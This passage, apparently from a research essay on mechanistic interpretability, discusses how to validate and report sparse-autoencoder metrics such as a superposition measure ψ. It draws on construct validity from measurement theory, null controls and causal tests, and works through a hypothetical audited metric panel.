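Suppose ψ is 1.3, 1.8 and 2.6 for SAEs with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. The highest and lowest values differ by 1.3 and the mean is 1.9, so the sensitivity is 1.3 / 1.9, or 0.68. Testing a wider range of settings can increase the difference but not reduce it, so researchers should state the range they tested.

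Completeness is the weak point for our purposes. Barez and colleagues define it as how much of a behaviour the identified components account for, but explained variance can be high even when a sparse autoencoder has missed most of the features. They also propose behavioural coverage, the share of prompts on which intervening on the components has at least some minimum effect. If the minimum is 5% and a component changes performance by 5% on every prompt, its coverage is 100%, even though other components may produce most of the behaviour. They acknowledge that their metrics aren't uniquely correct and that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

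*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes a shorter list of standards: falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None of the four families of methods it examines meets all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two.

### What measurement theory adds

Psychologists have faced the problem of deciding when to trust a measurement for much longer than interpretability researchers have. They call a quantity such as reasoning ability a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that, unlike a person's height, a construct cannot be measured directly. Superposition in a trained language model is a construct in this sense.

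*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, lists several kinds of evidence that a test measures its construct. One is content validity, which means that the test covers every important aspect of the construct. To call a panel of metrics complete is to claim that it has content validity. Our three numbers fall short because they omit which features occur together, which concepts those features stand for and whether later layers use them.

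Construct validity has at least three competing definitions, compared in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026). In Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity concerns whether the evidence justifies how people interpret and use a score. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl defined a construct by its place in a nomological network, a stated set of expected relations between the construct and other measures. In their account, validation means checking whether those relations hold.

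Freiesleben favours the nomological account for benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning. It doesn't require proof that a model has "reasoning" as an internal attribute, and it gives more guidance than the inferential account on what the word means. Under this account, researchers should write down the nomological network before they build the test.

Nobody seems to have published such a network for ψ, but we can sketch one. If ψ measures superposition, it should:

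- rise when a toy model represents more features in the same number of neurons;
- stay the same when someone retrains the SAE or changes its width;
- stay the same when the activations and the dictionary rotate together;
- agree with a measure of superposition that doesn't use an SAE.

The toy models of Bereska and colleagues support the first expectation. Splitting contradicts the part of the second about width. The third follows from algebra. The fourth has support in toy models, but nobody has tested it properly on trained language models.

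A failed expectation doesn't show which assumption is wrong. For example, ψ rose in some of the networks that adversarial training made more robust. Either ψ is a poor measure of superposition, or superposition doesn't cause adversarial vulnerability, or both. Freiesleben discusses the same problem for benchmarks and would usually doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. Doubting the metric first seems a sensible default for ψ too, since an SAE can easily change its value.

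### Testing what one direction represents

Measurement theory was developed around questionnaires and exams, so it isn't obvious that it works for activations. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence that it does. They tested whether a direction in a language model represents valence, here meaning whether an outcome is good or bad.

The model moved through a maze described in text. At some point an unavoidable wind carried it to a tile worth 15 or minus 15 points. In half of the conditions, a message announced this three steps ahead. To find the direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation after bad outcomes from the average after good ones. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random good outcome above a random bad one, so guessing scores 0.5.

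For convergent validity, the direction should work however the game reports the outcome. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on numerical reports scored 0.670 on those and 0.648 on reports in words, where guessing would score 0.5. It therefore kept 87% of its lead over guessing (0.148 / 0.170). This shows that the direction transfers, but both scores are too low to show that it identifies outcomes well.

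To have discriminant validity, a direction should not depend on how the outcome is presented to the model. The model received the same numerical report whether or not the outcome was announced, but a direction fitted on announced outcomes scored 0.830 on those and only 0.580 on unannounced ones. Its margin above 0.5 on unannounced outcomes was just 24% of its margin on announced ones.

The causal tests also gave mixed results. Pushing activations along the direction changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while each of eight control directions changed at most 1%. But removing the direction only reduced the difference between the model's behavior after good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303. After further training on the maze, the model depended on the direction more. Removing it at three layers then reduced a similar measure by 19%, compared with 2% before.

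Someone with only the decoding and steering results could easily have called this a valence direction. Li and colleagues conclude that it is related to value but isn't a pure measure of how good the outcome was. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on one's theory of valence. On some theories, an expected loss and a surprising one should feel different, and dependence on the announcement would then be evidence that the direction does represent valence, so the network of expectations has to come first.

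Metrics for neural network representations are in some ways easier to validate than psychological tests, because researchers can remove a direction and run the same input again, or build a network whose features they know. But layers of one network aren't independent the way test-takers are, and there is no mature theory of superposition to predict how the metrics should behave. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) also reports that what a model represents as factual can change during a conversation, whereas SAEs rely on features having fixed meanings. A panel of metrics validated on short passages might therefore not be valid for long conversations.

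### Must a metric track the true features?

Realists hold that a good metric must track features that really exist in the network. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* takes this position when it defines SAE quality as alignment with meaningful features, and the first of its five properties of a good metric is agreement with known quality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also take it by requiring explanations to refer to real entities. Borsboom takes the equivalent position on psychological tests.

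Pragmatists judge a description by what people can do with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the right explanation of a neural network depends on whether someone wants to describe, predict or control the network. But once researchers have declared their purpose, how well an explanation serves it is an objective matter.

The main objection to realism is that there may be no true features, or no unique set of them. Leask and colleagues found that some latents broke down into combinations of others, and that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE had no counterpart in a smaller one. Sparsity rules out most rotations, and about half of the latents in GPT-2 recurred in nearly every training run, so Lin and Liu go too far when they conclude that an SAE's dictionary is arbitrary up to rotation if there is no natural set of features. The evidence counts strongly against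 treating each latent as a basic unit, but less strongly against the network having features, because SAEs could be failing to find them.

Realists can reasonably reply that usefulness can't support a claim of completeness. Even if a dictionary has supported 100 successful edits, calling it complete makes a claim about edits that nobody has tried. Justifying that claim requires either a list of everything there was to capture or a reason to think the untried cases resemble the tried ones. A pragmatist can legitimately define completeness relative to a declared set of tasks, but "complete for these 100 edits" is a much narrower claim than "complete in general".

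Realists and pragmatists also each need something that the other side emphasises. A realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates, and a pragmatist needs null controls because random directions can also look useful.

A realist about a count such as ψ doesn't have to require a unique dictionary. If every acceptable dictionary gave about the same ψ, we could treat it as a property of the layer even without agreeing on the individual features. So far ψ seems to depend on the dictionary, because it rises when an SAE splits its latents.

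Which view to adopt depends on the claim. In a toy model, someone put the features there, so we can hold a metric to the realist standard. If a developer only wants to predict which layers will be hard to edit, a metric that predicts this well on new networks is good enough, whatever it measures. But "this layer holds 922 features" is a realist claim, and a metric's success at prediction doesn't establish that it's true.

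### An order for the checks

The proposals overlap enough to combine into the sequence below. The order is a synthesis and does not appear in any source. The last column marks the parts that are also synthesis.

| Check | What it requires of a panel | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | State the layer, the inputs, the level of claim, the assumptions, and a result that would refute it | Shi and colleagues; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Lin and Liu |
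| 2. Reliability | Repeat the evaluation, retrain the SAE and vary its settings | Barez and colleagues; *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* |
| 3. Ground truth | Compare each number with the right answer where the features are known | Shi and colleagues; *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* |
| 4. Null control | Recompute each number on random networks and random dictionaries | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
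| 5. Convergent and discriminant tests | Compare each number with other measures of the same property and of different ones | Freiesleben; Li and colleagues. Applying them to the panel is a synthesis |
| 6. Causal test | For a latent, both add and remove it. For a whole-layer number, change the property and see whether the number follows | Li and colleagues; Barez and colleagues. The whole-layer test is a synthesis |
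| 7. Scope | State where the result holds and which alternatives remain | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |

The claim comes first because it determines which of the other checks apply. Reliability comes next because noise limits everything after it. In classical test theory, the highest correlation that two measures can be expected to show is

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

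If ψ had a reliability of 0.5 and a label-based measure had a reliability of 0.8, their correlation could not exceed about 0.63, even if they measured the same property and differed only by noise. A researcher who skipped the reliability check might mistake a correlation of 0.5 for a failure of convergent validity when it is close to the maximum.

Ground-truth tests come before null controls because a metric that is wrong on known features is still wrong even if it passes a comparison with a random network. They also need fewer resources, since toy models train quickly. Causal tests come late because they need the most resources and because interpreting their results depends on knowing what the metric measures.

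The whole-layer causal test is the hardest to carry out. In a toy model, researchers can make the features rarer and check that ψ rises as the network represents more of them. In a trained language model, nobody can adjust superposition directly without changing much else, so the test has to rely on indirect changes, such as training similar networks at different widths.

### Auditing the panel

Our hypothetical panel had ψ = 1.8, a mean squared overlap of 0.02 and an explained variance of 0.85. We can suppose that the layer has 512 neurons. The table takes the claims roughly from the most modest to the most ambitious:

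| Claim | Verdict on the panel alone | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This SAE reconstructs 85% of the variance | Survives | The texts, the formula and the treatment of extreme tokens |
| Its latents are as evenly active as 922 equal ones | Survives as a description of the SAE | Its width, L0 and design |
| Its directions overlap ten times as much as random ones | Survives as a description of the SAE | The distribution of overlaps |
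| Training produced these values | Unsupported | The same numbers on random networks |
| The layer is in superposition | Unsupported | More than 512 distinct features that one decoder recovers |
| It is more crowded than a layer with ψ = 1.5 | Unsupported | Several SAEs per layer, and a check that they split features equally |
| Its features barely interfere | Unsupported | Readout errors for known features while others are active |
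| Switching off one latent removes one concept | Unsupported | Interventions on that latent, with control behaviours |
| The three numbers describe the layer completely | False | No further data can rescue it |

The top three claims still hold because they describe the dictionary, not the network. Even so, the overlap could reflect a single direction common to the whole dictionary rather than clusters of competing features. Suppose every latent's direction shares one common component that makes up 13.6% of its squared length, and the rest is random. Any two latents then have a cosine of about 0.136 from the common part, and the mean squared overlap is about 0.136² + 0.864²/511, or 0.02, which matches the panel's value. Plotting the overlaps, or recomputing them after subtracting the average direction, would reveal such a component.

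The claim of superposition needs evidence other than ψ, because splitting alone can push ψ above 1. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues use, a researcher could demonstrate superposition by listing more than 512 distinct features and showing that one decoder recovers them all to a stated accuracy. "Is in French" and "is not in French" should count as one feature.

To compare the two layers, a researcher would first check that retraining alone can't explain the difference of 0.3, and then repeat the comparison at several dictionary widths. If the first layer has the higher ψ at every width, the ranking could hold even though neither value means much by itself. SAEs may still split features more in one layer than in the other. Toy networks with known features could show how large a difference in ψ this splitting can produce.

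For the claim about switching off a latent, Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the absolute effects on all the behaviours tested. If switching off the latent changes the target by 0.30 and two control behaviours by 0.05 and 0.15, the specificity is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. Adding more control behaviours lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, so a score is hard to interpret without a list of the behaviours tested. A good score for one latent is not evidence about the thousands of others.

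More seeds or more random networks would not rescue the completeness claim, because the relabelled pentagon is already a counterexample. They would only measure the same three numbers more precisely. Adding metrics would detect some of the differences these numbers miss, but someone would still have to show that the longer panel misses no important difference.

### Reporting the panel

A better report would give the same three numbers with the evidence needed to interpret them. The values here are invented:

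| | Mean over five seeds (standard deviation) | Range over three widths | Range over 59 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 1.80 (0.05) | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| Mean squared overlap | 0.020 (0.001) | 0.016 to 0.027 | 0.002 to 0.004 |
| Explained variance | 0.850 (0.003) | 0.79 to 0.89 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

Beside the table, the researcher would state the model and layer, the texts, the SAE's design, width and L0, how the random networks were made, and the level of claim. A link to the dictionary would let others compute any metrics the panel omits.

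All three numbers in this example are repeatable, but only the overlap lies outside the range for random networks. Its p-value is 1/60, which just meets the corrected threshold for three tests. The researcher could say that training changed the overlap between the latents' directions, but would then have to check whether a common component explains the change. The other two numbers are no evidence of learned structure. ψ also varies so much with the width that "1.8 features per neuron" shouldn't appear in the abstract.

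This report requires 66 dictionaries: five at the main width, one at each of the other two widths, and 59 for the random networks. Those 59 are used to test the claim that the values come from training. A researcher who claims only that the SAE reconstructs 85% of the variance on a given set of texts can leave out the random networks.
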